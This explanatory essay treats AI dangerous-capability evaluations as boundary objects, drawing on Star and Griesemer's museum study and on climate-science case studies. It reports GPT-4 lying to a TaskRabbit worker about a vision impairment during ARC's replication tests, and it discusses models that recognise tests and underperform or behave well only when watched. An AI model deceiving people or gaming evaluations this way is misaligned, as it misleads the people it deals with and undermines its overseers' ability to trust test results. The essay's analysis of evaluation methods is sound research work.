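# Dangerous Capability Evaluations as Boundary Objects Between AI Companies, Regulators and the Public

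## What dangerous capability evaluations are and who uses the results

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Typical subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and models acting without human direction. AI companies test their own models, usually before release, and government institutes and independent organisations act as third-party evaluators. Regulators, researchers, journalists and the public read the same results for their own purposes. In science and technology studies, something that several groups share but use differently is called a boundary object.

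An early example is the testing of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Before the release, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluations team later became the organisation METR. ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could keep itself running and spread without help. Its staff connected the model to a small program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. They then tested whether this program, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model, ARC found the versions it tested "ineffective" at autonomous replication. However, ARC had not fine-tuned the model (trained it further for these tasks), and it never had the final version, which could take in more text at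 once and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could judge the released model reliably.

The press reported on a different passage from the same pages. During one task the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether they were talking to a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment. Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human* said GPT-4 had "tricked, or actively deceived, a real human". The Washington Times (2023) and Business Insider's *The latest version of ChatGPT told a TaskRabbit worker* (2023) also wrote that the model had tricked someone. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue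 of AI failures, records the episode as Incident 498, and its *TaskRabbit worker* page lists the worker as harmed.

The testers later published the transcript because the excerpt had drawn "more attention than we anticipated". According to ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, they had given the model the task of hiring a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and had supplied a false name, logins and a debit card. A researcher operated the web browser by hand, following the model's commands. When the model got stuck, the researcher replaced its reasoning with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The plan still failed, because the puzzle had timed out by the time the model went to submit the worker's last answer. Nobody wrote the lie for the model, so the episode is decent evidence that GPT-4 would produce a plausible falsehood when one was useful. But the model had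 so much help that the episode is poor evidence it could manage by itself.

ARC's team stopped giving this kind of help in its next study. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on resource acquisition, self-copying and adaptation to new obstacles. A summary of that work, *ARC Evals new report*, judged it highly unlikely that casual users could bring these versions of GPT-4 near autonomous replication without fine-tuning. The released GPT-4 did complete three tasks that the early version had not, so the condition about the final version mattered.

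### Four forms of test

The cheapest form of evaluation is the question set, which works like an exam. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model for computer code, includes scores on VCT, a set of virology questions. Human experts scored 22.0 percent, and Qwen3-Coder, one of the comparison models, scored 25.7 percent with a margin of 8.0 points either way, so the model may be better or worse than the experts. The report gives the experts' score a margin of zero, although another panel of experts might have scored differently. Written questions also test knowledge of laboratory work rather than the ability to do it.

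Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, as ARC did, and testers watch how far it gets. GPT-4 needed a researcher to click buttons for it, but newer models need much less help. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store with one manual intervention, which they considered avoidable. They argue that ordinary benchmarks can overstate or understate what a model does in practice, because benchmark designers favour short tasks that are cheap to run and that a computer can grade. Long, messy tasks produce small samples, which people have to interpret by hand.

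In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model interactively and try to make it produce something harmful. Cybersecurity experts hired by OpenAI found that GPT-4 could explain some weaknesses in short pieces of code but did badly at building working attacks. Red-teamers who asked it about weapons got vaguer or less accurate answers when they requested multi-step instructions. Such work usually has no answer key, so the result rests on the expert's judgement. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) repeats the standard warning that failing to find flaws does not show that a system is safe.

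An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model. GPT-4's red-teamers did a rough version of this when they put the same weapons-related questions to the model and to search engines, and found that the model sometimes saved several hours of research. A full study randomly assigns participants to the two conditions, as a drug trial does. This takes time and willing participants, and few researchers do it. Burden and colleagues surveyed more than 125 evaluation papers and counted four real-world impact studies, a category that includes uplift studies. Specialists disagree about whether uplift studies count as capability evaluations. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) includes them, while *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) treats experiments that measure the effect of AI assistance on people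 as a separate kind of evaluation.

### Capability, propensity and residual risk

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a model's capability as something it would usually succeed at "if it tried". Propensity is what the model tends to do. A model that could explain how to make a bioweapon but reliably refuses has the capability without the propensity. This distinction largely explains the two stories about GPT-4. ARC reported that the model lacked a capability, replication, while the newspapers reported on a propensity, lying to get a job done. The newspapers had good reason to find the lying interesting, but ARC's replication test could not properly measure that propensity.

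Evaluators have put much more work into measuring capabilities than propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) attributes the lag to the lack of a formal model for propensities, and offers one that extends the statistics of exam scoring. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 across models between general ability and safe choices. Differences in ability therefore account for roughly one percent of the variation in safety, which gives little support for using one measurement for both.

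Residual risk is what remains after safeguards, such as training a model to refuse, monitoring its users or restricting who gets access. A very capable model behind strong safeguards may therefore pose less residual risk than a weaker model that anyone can download and modify. Safety engineers define risk by the severity and likelihood of harm, and a capability test does not directly measure either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) concludes that evaluation results "alone cannot express risk". In GPT-4's weapons tests, for example, OpenAI pointed out that an attacker would need materials and equipment, which are hard to get, as well as information, and its red-teamers did not estimate how likely anyone was to try.

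### From a score to a decision

Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual routine. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, try to get the model to do those tasks, and trigger some action if it succeeds. Somebody has to make a judgement at each of the several steps between a model's score and its release.

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most it can do through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. Too little elicitation produces a low score and a false belief that the model is incapable. How much is enough depends on the threat. For misuse, testers need to get at least as much out of the model as a malicious user could, and they can give themselves an advantage by working with a version that has no safety training. For harm that a model might cause on its own, they need to come close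 to its true limit, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to show that they have. Companies often give outside testers limited access, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Access can range from sending prompts and reading replies to inspecting the model's inner workings.

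Evaluation awareness makes test results harder to interpret. Some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to match, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release on an expert assessment that Yoshua Bengio chaired. A model that recognises a test may underperform, which makes its score too low, or behave well, which can make the result of a propensity test falsely reassuring. Testers therefore have to judge whether the model will behave the same way with users.

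**The claim about capability.** A score is a fact about one set of tasks on one occasion, and a capability is something that testers infer from it. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, use a formula from the theory of human exams to show what the inference takes for granted:

φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the score, θ is the true ability and ε is random error, which averages out over many questions. For AI models they propose a longer version:

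φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε

The extra terms stand for the wording of the question (x), the model's settings (h) and the surrounding context (c), such as instructions the model received beforehand. Each shifts the score systematically, so repeating the test does not remove the shift. If a badly chosen prompt lowers a model's score by 15 points, a hundred runs with that prompt will give a very precise figure that is 15 points too low.

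The meaning of a score also depends on how well the proxy task stands in for the dangerous one. A low score is reassuring only if a model can't cause the harm without being able to do the proxy task. Treating a high score as evidence of danger requires a separate argument, since making a virus takes more than the ability to pass a virology exam. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint statement, acknowledges that current tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful capability.

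A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Policies usually describe thresholds in words, so someone has to decide which score matches the description and how close to that score is too close. A safety margin would allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test, but Ziosi and colleagues observe that companies often leave one out. When tests can't show whether a model has crossed the threshold, a company may treat it as if it had. This is called precautionary classification, and it reflects the state of the evidence as well as the model's abilities.

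**The choice of safeguards.** The company then judges which safeguards fit the capability and how well they will withstand people who try to get round them. Under ordinary risk management, it should assess the risk again with the safeguards in place, and add more or hold the model back if the risk is still too high. It can't rely on the first capability score for this, because testers often switch the safeguards off to obtain it.

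Release can mean open download, access through the company's own servers, or a gradual rollout to chosen customers. The company must weigh several risks together, and Ziosi and colleagues find no settled rule on whether one unacceptable risk should outweigh acceptable results everywhere else. Some developers now write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. Companies often use their most advanced models internally first, so a model may be in use well before its public release.

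### Four groups of readers

Burden and colleagues note that developers and regulators use "capability evaluation" to mean a test of whether a system is safe to deploy, while businesses that buy AI use it to mean a test of whether the system can take over some of their work. Readers who care about danger also read the same report with different questions in mind.

The company uses the results to decide whether to release the model. It has a launch date, customers and competitors, and it must decide on the evidence it has. A preliminary negative result on GPT-4's autonomy was enough for OpenAI to release the model, although the experiments needed for a reliable judgement had not yet been done. OpenAI described the launch as a balance between reducing risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment.

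A regulator wants to know whether the company has met a duty, which depends partly on whether it ran the tests, documented them and acted on them. An official can often check this without settling whether the tests measure the right thing. To address that question, Barnett and Thiergart want the law to require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, with review by outside experts, and to stop development if the justifications fail. This standard would be demanding, because they think many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified.

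Researchers ask whether the measurement is valid. To judge this, they need the details that Carro and colleagues list, including the exact model version, its tools, the number of attempts it was allowed, the metric and the baseline. For them, ARC's result applies to a few early versions of GPT-4 inside one simple program. Many of these researchers work for AI companies, and the same person may ask about both validity and the launch.

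Journalists and the public ask whether people should worry, and by 2026 they were asking about the testers as well as the models. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR on doubts about the science of evaluation and the independence of evaluators. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, wrote that AI systems were changing faster than the methods for testing them. CalMatters reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. A capability score can't settle whether people should worry, because it doesn't measure how likely harm is or how bad it would be.

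## The theory of boundary objects

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer developed the theory of boundary objects from the archives of a zoology museum, where groups had shared things without agreeing on what those things meant. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), they wrote that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation nor for the successful conduct of work", and they rejected the idea that scientists cooperate because nature forces them to agree.

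### The museum at Berkeley

Annie Montague Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1908. She paid for the building, the staff and the expeditions, approved spending in minute detail, and contributed more than 20,000 specimens. She wanted a record of California's animals before farms and towns replaced them, and took little interest in theory. Joseph Grinnell, the director she hired, thought Darwin had said too little about the environmental forces behind natural selection, and wanted to show how changing environments drive it. For this he needed animals from the same places over many decades, with the exact location and date of each capture.

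Alexander and Grinnell depended on people who shared only some of these aims. Amateur naturalists enjoyed camping and collecting, and wanted scientists to take their conservation work seriously. Trappers wanted money. Alexander complained in 1911 that she could hardly persuade a trapper to kill an animal "without whacking him on the head", which broke the skull. The university's administrators wanted prestige because Berkeley was competing with older universities in the east. They judged the museum's value by how much Alexander spent on it, which upset her.

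Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success to standardised methods and boundary objects. The methods were strict but simple. Grinnell told collectors to number everything from an expedition in a single series, record the altitude and county of each capture, pack even droppings with care, and punctuate carefully. A collector could do all this without knowing any evolutionary theory, and a biologist could use the results long afterwards. The instructions explained how to collect but not why, so people with different beliefs about evolution did not have to resolve their differences. Grinnell also had to keep the rules easy enough that people on a camping trip would follow them.

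Along with common methods, shared specimens, field notes, maps and the idea of California as a place worth preserving held the groups together, though each group used these in its own way. Star and Griesemer call such things boundary objects, which are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" and "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". They are loosely structured when groups use them in common and become tightly structured when one group uses them for its own work. A coyote skin was income to a trapper and evidence about habitats to Grinnell, but both could still recognise it as the same skin. These objects emerged as the groups worked together, and nobody designed them as a system.

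This account differs from an earlier one by the sociologists Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law. In theirs, a scientist recruits allies, reinterprets their concerns to suit a research programme, and becomes the person everyone has to go through. At Berkeley, several people were recruiting allies at once. Grinnell needed Alexander's money, Alexander needed Grinnell's expertise, and either could lose the collectors by demanding too much. Something similar is plausible in AI evaluation, where companies, government institutes and independent testers each want others to rely on their way of judging a model.

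One successful museum is weak support for a general theory. Star and Griesemer call their discussion suggestive and admit to a managerial bias. The university kept Grinnell's and Alexander's letters in its central archives, while the amateur collectors' papers are scattered. The trappers appear mostly in Alexander's complaints, and they may well have thought they were getting a poor price.

### Four types, and their counterparts in AI

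Star and Griesemer distinguish four types of boundary object, each with a rough counterpart in AI evaluation. They say the list is incomplete and that real objects usually mix the types.

A repository is an ordered collection with a standard index, such as a library or the museum itself. People take what they need without having to explain their purpose to other users. A test suite, which is a collection of questions and tasks, works this way for those who have access to it. A company can run the whole suite before a launch, a government institute can pick out the cyberattack tasks, and a researcher can study one badly worded question. But developers often keep dangerous test items private, partly so that later models do not learn the answers in training. Most readers therefore see only a total score, which they cannot break down to find the part they need. A suite also stops being informative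 once models get nearly everything right, whereas Grinnell expected his specimens to become more useful with age.

An ideal type is a description loose enough to cover many cases without exactly matching any of them. Star and Griesemer's example is the species, which a collector and a theorist can both discuss even though no single bird is the species. The label for a capability threshold, such as "high" biological capability, is similarly loose because it leaves out the model version, the tools and the amount of elicitation. An engineer can link the label to test scores, while an executive links it to a launch decision. But the consequences of classification differ. Little depended on which subspecies Grinnell assigned a sparrow to, whereas a company that puts its own model above a threshold may have to pay for stronger safeguards, which gives it a financial reason to prefer a reading of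 the label that puts the model below the threshold.

Coincident boundaries are shared outlines that each group fills in differently. The amateurs' maps of California showed campsites and trails, while the biologists' maps had shaded areas for "life zones", an ecological concept. Both had the same state border. A risk category such as "biological risk" also gives people a common outline. A company may fill it with virology questions, and a security official with the supply of laboratory equipment. But nobody has defined the limits of a risk category as precisely as a state border. It is not clear, for example, whether "cyber risk" includes a model's skill at finding software flaws that defenders also want to find. Two groups can therefore use the same category name for different risks and notice only when they compare their results.

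Collectors all used the museum's standardised form to record the same kinds of information about each animal, so Grinnell could compare a capture in the desert with one in the mountains without having seen either. A system card, the document in which a company reports a model's tests and safeguards, likewise informs people who were not there when the work was done. This is the weakest match of the four. Grinnell needed the data and wrote the instructions, and the collectors had no stake in his theory. But a company chooses the headings of its own system card, fills them in, and has a product to sell. A fixed sheet for the details that Carro and colleagues ask evaluators to report would be a closer match if an outside body decided what went on it.

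### Star's correction

The concept became very popular. Huvila, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *Boundary Objects in Information Science*, found that the 1989 paper had over 6,300 citations on Google Scholar, and listed studies that treat cancer, gender, water and musical scores as boundary objects. Audiences kept asking Star whether anything was not a boundary object. Star (2010), in *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière !*, the French edition of "This Is Not a Boundary Object", replied that most users of the concept had picked up only one part of it, interpretive flexibility, and taken it for the whole idea. Interpretive flexibility is the capacity of one thing to carry different meanings for different groups, and almost everything has it, including words.

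Star (2017), in the posthumous German collection *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung*, which includes the essay, describes further conditions for a boundary object. The groups must share work, which for Star includes even surfing and hiking together, and the object must grow out of what that work requires. The groups must also move back and forth between a vague version of the object that they hold in common and the more precise versions that each makes for its own use. Cooperation without consensus depends on this movement, since people can return to the vague version whenever the precise ones clash.

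Star had seen the pattern in the history of brain research. In the nineteenth century, the physiologist David Ferrier applied electric current to the brains of monkeys to find out what each area controlled. He then copied the circles marking those areas onto a drawing of a human brain. Star compares this to explaining Cleveland's traffic with a map of the Paris metro. Ferrier's paper was still a great success. Clinicians and physiologists could point to the map when they talked to one another, and adapt it when they needed a map they could use in an operation or a study of brain damage.

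Ferrier's map also shows a danger in judging an object by how well people cooperate around it. Ferrier extrapolated from monkeys to humans, much as evaluators extrapolate from a model's test score to its behaviour in use. The map's popularity was not evidence that his extrapolation was correct, and a surgeon who relied on the common version could have cut in the wrong place.

Many things that people interpret differently are not boundary objects, because the concept requires shared work. Star was often asked about national flags, and answered that people do interpret the American flag differently, but that saying so is not very informative. She would rather study how the people who make, advertise and sell flags manage to work together. She thought the concept was most useful at the scale of organisations.

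By this standard, the TaskRabbit story was not a boundary object between ARC and the newspapers, because although they understood the episode differently, they had no task in common. ARC's finding about replication comes closer. OpenAI and ARC both had a use for the test, and they shared a loose statement that GPT-4 was "ineffective" at replicating. ARC also had its detailed record of the tasks, and OpenAI had a release decision to make. Reading about a result in a newspaper is not joint work, so Star's concept probably applies to citizens only if they have some further role, such as taking part in a consultation on a law.

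### What happens when administrators fix the meaning

Star noticed that over time people, often administrators or regulators, try to control the movement between the loose and precise versions of a boundary object and want a single version to serve as both. Her example is the geographic database. Older maps and written descriptions of a place often worked as boundary objects, but once officials convert them into standard coordinates, the difference between the common map and the local one disappears.

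Some cases don't fit any given standard, and officials put them in what Star calls residual categories, such as "none of the above" or "not elsewhere classified". She had found a sad example in the papers of the English brain researchers, who gave the families of epileptic patients printed forms for recording symptoms and the times of seizures. The families filled in the forms and added notes in the margins about too much hot soup, the night air or a carriage ride alone. The researchers treated the notes as unimportant. In Star's account, people whose knowledge or circumstances do not fit the standard may eventually form their own groups and create new boundary objects, and the cycle starts again.

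Regulators, and lawmakers who write thresholds into statute, could replace the phrase "substantial help with making a biological weapon" with a pass mark on a set of virology questions. Companies would then know what standard they had to meet, and officials could compare them fairly. But a biologist who thinks that written questions are a poor measure of laboratory skill could no longer use the shared term to mean what she thinks matters. Some models also could not be placed clearly above or below the pass mark, for instance because they behave differently when they recognise a test. Precautionary classification already resembles a residual category, since it covers uncertain cases. It might well become a new boundary object, which a company treats as proof of its caution and a journalist treats as proof of danger.

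Star thought standardising climate data could help humanity enormously, but that standardisation could also go too far, as with electronic surveillance. The case for giving an evaluation a fixed meaning gets stronger as the test gets better, because a precise pass mark on a bad test gives official standing to wrong results.

### The critics

Everyone in the museum example fares fairly well, and critics suspect that the concept makes cooperation look more innocent than it is. In *The politics of boundary objects*, Huvila (2011) examined archaeological reports, which pass between groups with conflicting interests. Huvila argues that people use such documents to gain authority over other groups and to establish hegemony within their own, roughly a position in which their view seems the natural one. On this view, making or reshaping a boundary object is always a bid for power. That claim is hard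 to test, because even a generous compromise would count as such a bid. It is easier to accept that whoever writes the shared document gains an advantage, which would apply to AI companies because they write their own system cards.

In *Boundary objects and organizational knowledge*, Oswick discusses the reports of public inquiries, which politicians, lawyers, companies and the public all use. The inquiry into the disaster that destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform took evidence from 217 witnesses, and its report presented interpretations as facts that added up to the truth. Drawing on an earlier analysis by Brown, Oswick argues that reports in this style defend the standing of official institutions and marginalise other readings. Oswick also observes that people who write shared records think about who will read them later. Participants in a meeting speak differently because someone is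 taking minutes, and Oswick thinks it conceivable that doctors write medical notes with a lawsuit in mind. Oswick relies on other researchers' studies. Still, a company that publishes a system card knows that regulators, and perhaps courts, will read it.

A shared object can also fail to connect anyone. Oswick returns to a study by Sapsed and Salter of a large computing company that used common project-management tools across several sites. Staff tended to avoid the tools where teams never met in person or lines of authority were unclear. Sapsed and Salter attributed this largely to distance, but Oswick suspects that service staff and operations staff thought about the work in different terms. According to doc.surf's *boundary object*, an encyclopedia article, Kimble, Grenier and Goglio-Primard (2010) found the usual account of boundary objects too mechanical and wanted it to include the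 politics between groups and the motives of the people who choose the object. In AI evaluation, that choice carries considerable power, because a company that runs question sets instead of uplift studies also decides what everyone else will argue about.

*The science-policy interface of ecological governance* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes boundary objects as both "glue" and "blindfold". The paper reviews environmental policy in China, including the "ecological protection red line", a legally binding map of land that developers may not build on. Scientists, planners and investors use the map for their own purposes. But experts and officials who draw the line from above may overlook the livelihoods of people who live on the protected land. Another policy asks departments to manage mountains, waters, forests, lakes, grasses and sands as one system. Nearly everyone can support that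 goal, but some projects carried it out by planting a single tree species across dry regions, where many of the trees died.

The tree planting is the best evidence in the review. Another example, a luxury resort that a local government promotes as ecotourism, is hypothetical. Wang and colleagues also defined the "glue" and "blindfold" effects before sorting policy documents into them, so finding both was to be expected. Their work shows that one object can have both effects, but not how often concealment outweighs cooperation. They recommend checking for power imbalances before introducing a new object, and judging an indicator by whether the process behind it was open to the people it affects.

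### Replies to the critics

Star and Griesemer anticipated some of these objections. They acknowledge that cooperation has limits, and they name coercion, silencing and the imposition of one group's representations as other ways of dealing with conflicting concerns. They also argue that a protocol is sure to fail if it simply imposes one group's vision on the rest. This is too optimistic, because people put up with imposed standards when they have no alternative.

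Star and Geoffrey Bowker later limited the concept to cases where groups are relatively equal, according to *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects (cont'd.)*, part of an online introduction to the subject. Weights and measures that colonial regimes imposed on their subjects therefore do not count as boundary objects.

That restriction answers the critics but makes it doubtful that AI evaluations qualify as boundary objects. The company has the model, usually chooses the tests, and decides how much outsiders may see. A small testing organisation that depends on the company's permission is hardly its equal. Governments, however, can pass laws, and no company can make a newspaper accept its reading of a result. An evaluation may therefore be a boundary object between a company and a regulator, but closer to an imposed standard for the outside tester.

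Defenders can also distinguish leaving a disagreement alone from hiding it. Grinnell and the collectors could see that they wanted different things, and neither lost anything by not discussing evolution. A disagreement is hidden when one group would change its behaviour if it knew what the others meant, even if nobody intended to mislead it. For example, an official may believe that "below the threshold" means "unlikely to cause harm", when the company means only that the model failed certain tasks. She may then approve something she would otherwise have stopped.

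### Two rival concepts

Boundary objects are fairly stable, but many of the things that people pass between groups are not. Charlotte Lee proposed the term boundary negotiating artifact for documents, models and other things that people use while still working out what those things mean. Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, apply the term to the EU's AI regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop AI systems under the supervision of a national authority. They point out that 99 percent accuracy at recognising objects may be fine for a security camera but unacceptable for a self-driving car that has to detect pedestrians, so someone has to work out what the number means for each use. They built a software tool in which companies, technical experts and officials match legal requirements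 to tests and look at the results together. They have not yet fully evaluated the tool with its users, so it is too early to say whether it helps.

Lee's term "boundary negotiating artifact" fits much of AI evaluation better than Star's "boundary object". Examples include a draft result that a tester and a company are still arguing over, and a threshold whose definition changes with every new version of a policy. Problems arise when readers outside the negotiation mistake an unfinished result for a settled one.

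The political scientist David Guston wrote about boundary organisations rather than objects. A boundary organisation works between science and politics, involves people from both, and answers to both. Government institutes that test AI models are obvious candidates, provided that scientists can challenge their methods and elected officials can challenge their priorities. An organisation has an advantage over a document because its staff can speak up when someone misreads a result. But it can also lose its independence, especially if it needs a company's goodwill to get access to the next model.

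### Five questions for an evaluation result

The theory and the objections to it suggest five questions, which apply equally well to older kinds of result such as climate figures and missile tests. Examples chosen for their fame will over-represent conflict, because cases usually become famous when people quarrel over them. Hardly anyone writes about a result that engineers and officials use together without trouble. ARC's finding about replication can illustrate this.

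1. What stays the same across groups? In this case it was a short statement about the model. The conditions attached to it were easy to lose when people repeated it.

2. What does each group do with it? Actions are better evidence than stated opinions. OpenAI went ahead with its release, while ARC went on to run a stricter study.

3. What joint action does it allow? OpenAI could release GPT-4 with an outside test on record, and ARC could study a powerful model before the public had it. Without any joint action there is only a text that people read in different ways.

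4. Which disagreement does it leave unstated? OpenAI printed the limits of the test, so it did not hide those. But people could accept the finding, limits included, and still disagree about whether a preliminary test was enough to justify a release.

5. Who bears the cost if that disagreement surfaces? If the final version had turned out to replicate well, OpenAI would have had to explain its decision and ARC might have lost credibility. People who had no say in the release would have had to live with the consequences.

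## Historical case studies: climate figures and missile tests

Governments have negotiated treaties and bought weapons using numbers that they understood quite differently from the scientists and engineers who produced them. Sociologists have traced several of these numbers from the laboratory or test range to the people who acted on them. Some stayed in use for decades, while others were publicly discredited within about two years.

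### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is how far Earth's average surface temperature would eventually rise if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C. Charney had results from two climate models, which gave 2°C and 4°C. According to RealClimate's *Climate sensitivity* (2006), he averaged them to get 3°C, then widened the range by half a degree at each end to allow for error. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, still gave the same range in 2001.

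Lahn's *Boundary Objects* recounts this history, drawing on *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998) by Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues. Modellers first used climate sensitivity, the amount a model warms when its carbon dioxide is doubled, to compare their models. When they began to write reports for policymakers, they used the same figure to summarise how much warming to expect. In 1995 the IPCC's chair, Bert Bolin, presented the estimated range to governments at the first UN climate conference as one of the main messages from science. By then, people in climate policy were treating sensitivity as a measurable property of the planet. Their interest also changed the research by giving scientists a reason to determine the true value as well as to compare models.

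The meaning of the range changed too. In 1979 it covered the results of two models plus a margin. By 1990 the IPCC had models with sensitivities from 1.9 to 5.2°C. It kept 1.5 to 4.5°C as a judgement, although some results were above it, and lowered the best guess to 2.5°C. In 2013 the IPCC gave the same range, but now it meant that the true value had at least a two-in-three chance of lying inside. Someone who compared only the ranges could easily have concluded that scientists had learned nothing in 34 years.

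Governments could act together without agreeing on the value of climate sensitivity. In the 1992 UN climate convention, they promised to avoid "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not define "dangerous". Lahn describes how the debate over a definition came to focus on a temperature limit, partly because climate sensitivity had already made temperature the common measure. The EU adopted a limit of 2°C in 1996, and the UN followed in 2010. Governments could support that limit whatever they believed about sensitivity, although the true sensitivity determines how much carbon dioxide the limit allows.

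Social pressure may be one reason the range lasted so long. *Beyond consensus* (van der Sluijs, van Est and Riphagen, 2010) says that panels seeking consensus tend to anchor on what earlier panels said, and that the IPCC reports scientific dissent in its long chapters but leaves it out of the summaries that policymakers read. There is some direct evidence that the setting affects what experts will endorse. *Closure of Disputes in Assessments of Climate Change in The Netherlands* (van der Sluijs and van Eijndhoven, 1998) compared two Dutch panels that shared many members and found that they handled scientific disputes differently. It attributes this to the commitments the experts had made in each setting, not to their scientific schools. However, two panels in one small country are weak evidence for a general rule.

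The other explanation is physical. Knutti and Hegerl (2008), in *The equilibrium sensitivity of the Earth’s temperature to radiation changes*, find that the physics makes high values fundamentally hard to rule out. A standard formula shows why:

ΔT = 1.2 / (1 − f)

Here ΔT is the eventual warming, 1.2°C is roughly what doubled carbon dioxide would cause by itself, and f is the strength of the feedbacks that amplify it, such as extra water vapour in warmer air. The warming is 2.4°C if f is 0.5, 3°C if f is 0.6, 4°C if f is 0.7 and 6°C if f is 0.8. Equal increases in f produce larger and larger increases in warming, so scientists can learn a lot about feedbacks and still be unable to rule out very high warming. Carbon Brief's *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'* also quotes the view that researchers were getting better at recognising uncertainty, which masked how much they had learned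 about the climate.

The physics explains why nobody could lower the top of the range, but not why successive panels kept both of Charney's endpoints exactly, so anchoring probably played some part. Still, the range changed when the evidence improved. The IPCC raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 and moved it back to 1.5°C in 2013, when it also declined to give a best estimate because different kinds of evidence conflicted. Pearce (2013) wondered what this would mean for policymakers, who often prefer "just one number". A large 2020 review, summarised by RealClimate, tested how wrong its assumptions would need to be to change the answer and arrived at a range of 2.3 to 4.5°C. The IPCC's 2021 figures, quoted by Skeptical Science, are a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a best estimate of 3°C, which is also the average Charney took from his two models.

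### Global warming potentials

In the late 1980s the United States and some other countries wanted a climate agreement that covered all greenhouse gases. Nearly every part of an industrial economy produces carbon dioxide, so governments found it easier to accept a duty to cut greenhouse gases in general. Skodvin (1999), in *Making climate change negotiable*, explains that this created a strong demand for a way to convert one gas into another. Atmospheric scientists were already working on one, and the IPCC published it in 1990 as the global warming potential (GWP). It compares the heat that a tonne of gas traps over a chosen period with the heat that a tonne of carbon dioxide traps over the same period:

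GWP(H) = heat trapped by 1 tonne of the gas over H years ÷ heat trapped by 1 tonne of carbon dioxide over H years

The choice of H, the time horizon, matters a great deal for methane because methane decays with a lifetime of about 12 years. Adding up how much of one tonne is still in the air at each moment gives 12 × (1 − e^(−H/12)) tonne-years, which is 9.7 over 20 years and 12.0 over 100. Much of a tonne of carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and the IPCC's standard decay curve gives about 14 tonne-years over 20 years and 52 over 100. The ratio of methane to carbon dioxide is therefore about 0.69 over 20 years and 0.23 over 100. While in the air, methane traps roughly 120 times as much heat per tonne as carbon dioxide, including its indirect effects. Multiplying the two ratios by 120 gives approximately the values the IPCC published in 2013: 84 over 20 years and 28 over 100.

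Suppose a company can afford either to stop a leak of one tonne of methane or to cut 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide. On a 20-year horizon, the methane counts as 84 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the company should stop the leak. On a 100-year horizon, it counts as only 28 tonnes, so the company should cut carbon dioxide instead. Physics can't determine which horizon is right, because that depends on how much people care about warming in the next few decades compared with later. The choice also affects national totals. Skodvin reports that total emissions for New Zealand, which emits a lot of methane, would fall by 70 percent if the horizon changed from 20 to 500 years.

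Scientists regarded the choice of time horizon for global warming potentials (GWPs) as an open question. According to Lahn, the IPCC offered three horizons in 1990 "as candidates for discussion". Policymakers wanted an exchange rate between gases, and in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 they adopted the 100-year figures, a choice Skodvin calls arbitrary. Under the protocol, countries could meet their targets by cutting any of six gases or groups of gases, and could trade the reductions. By 2009, users had "widely and deeply accepted" GWPs, according to the atmospheric scientist Shine (2009).

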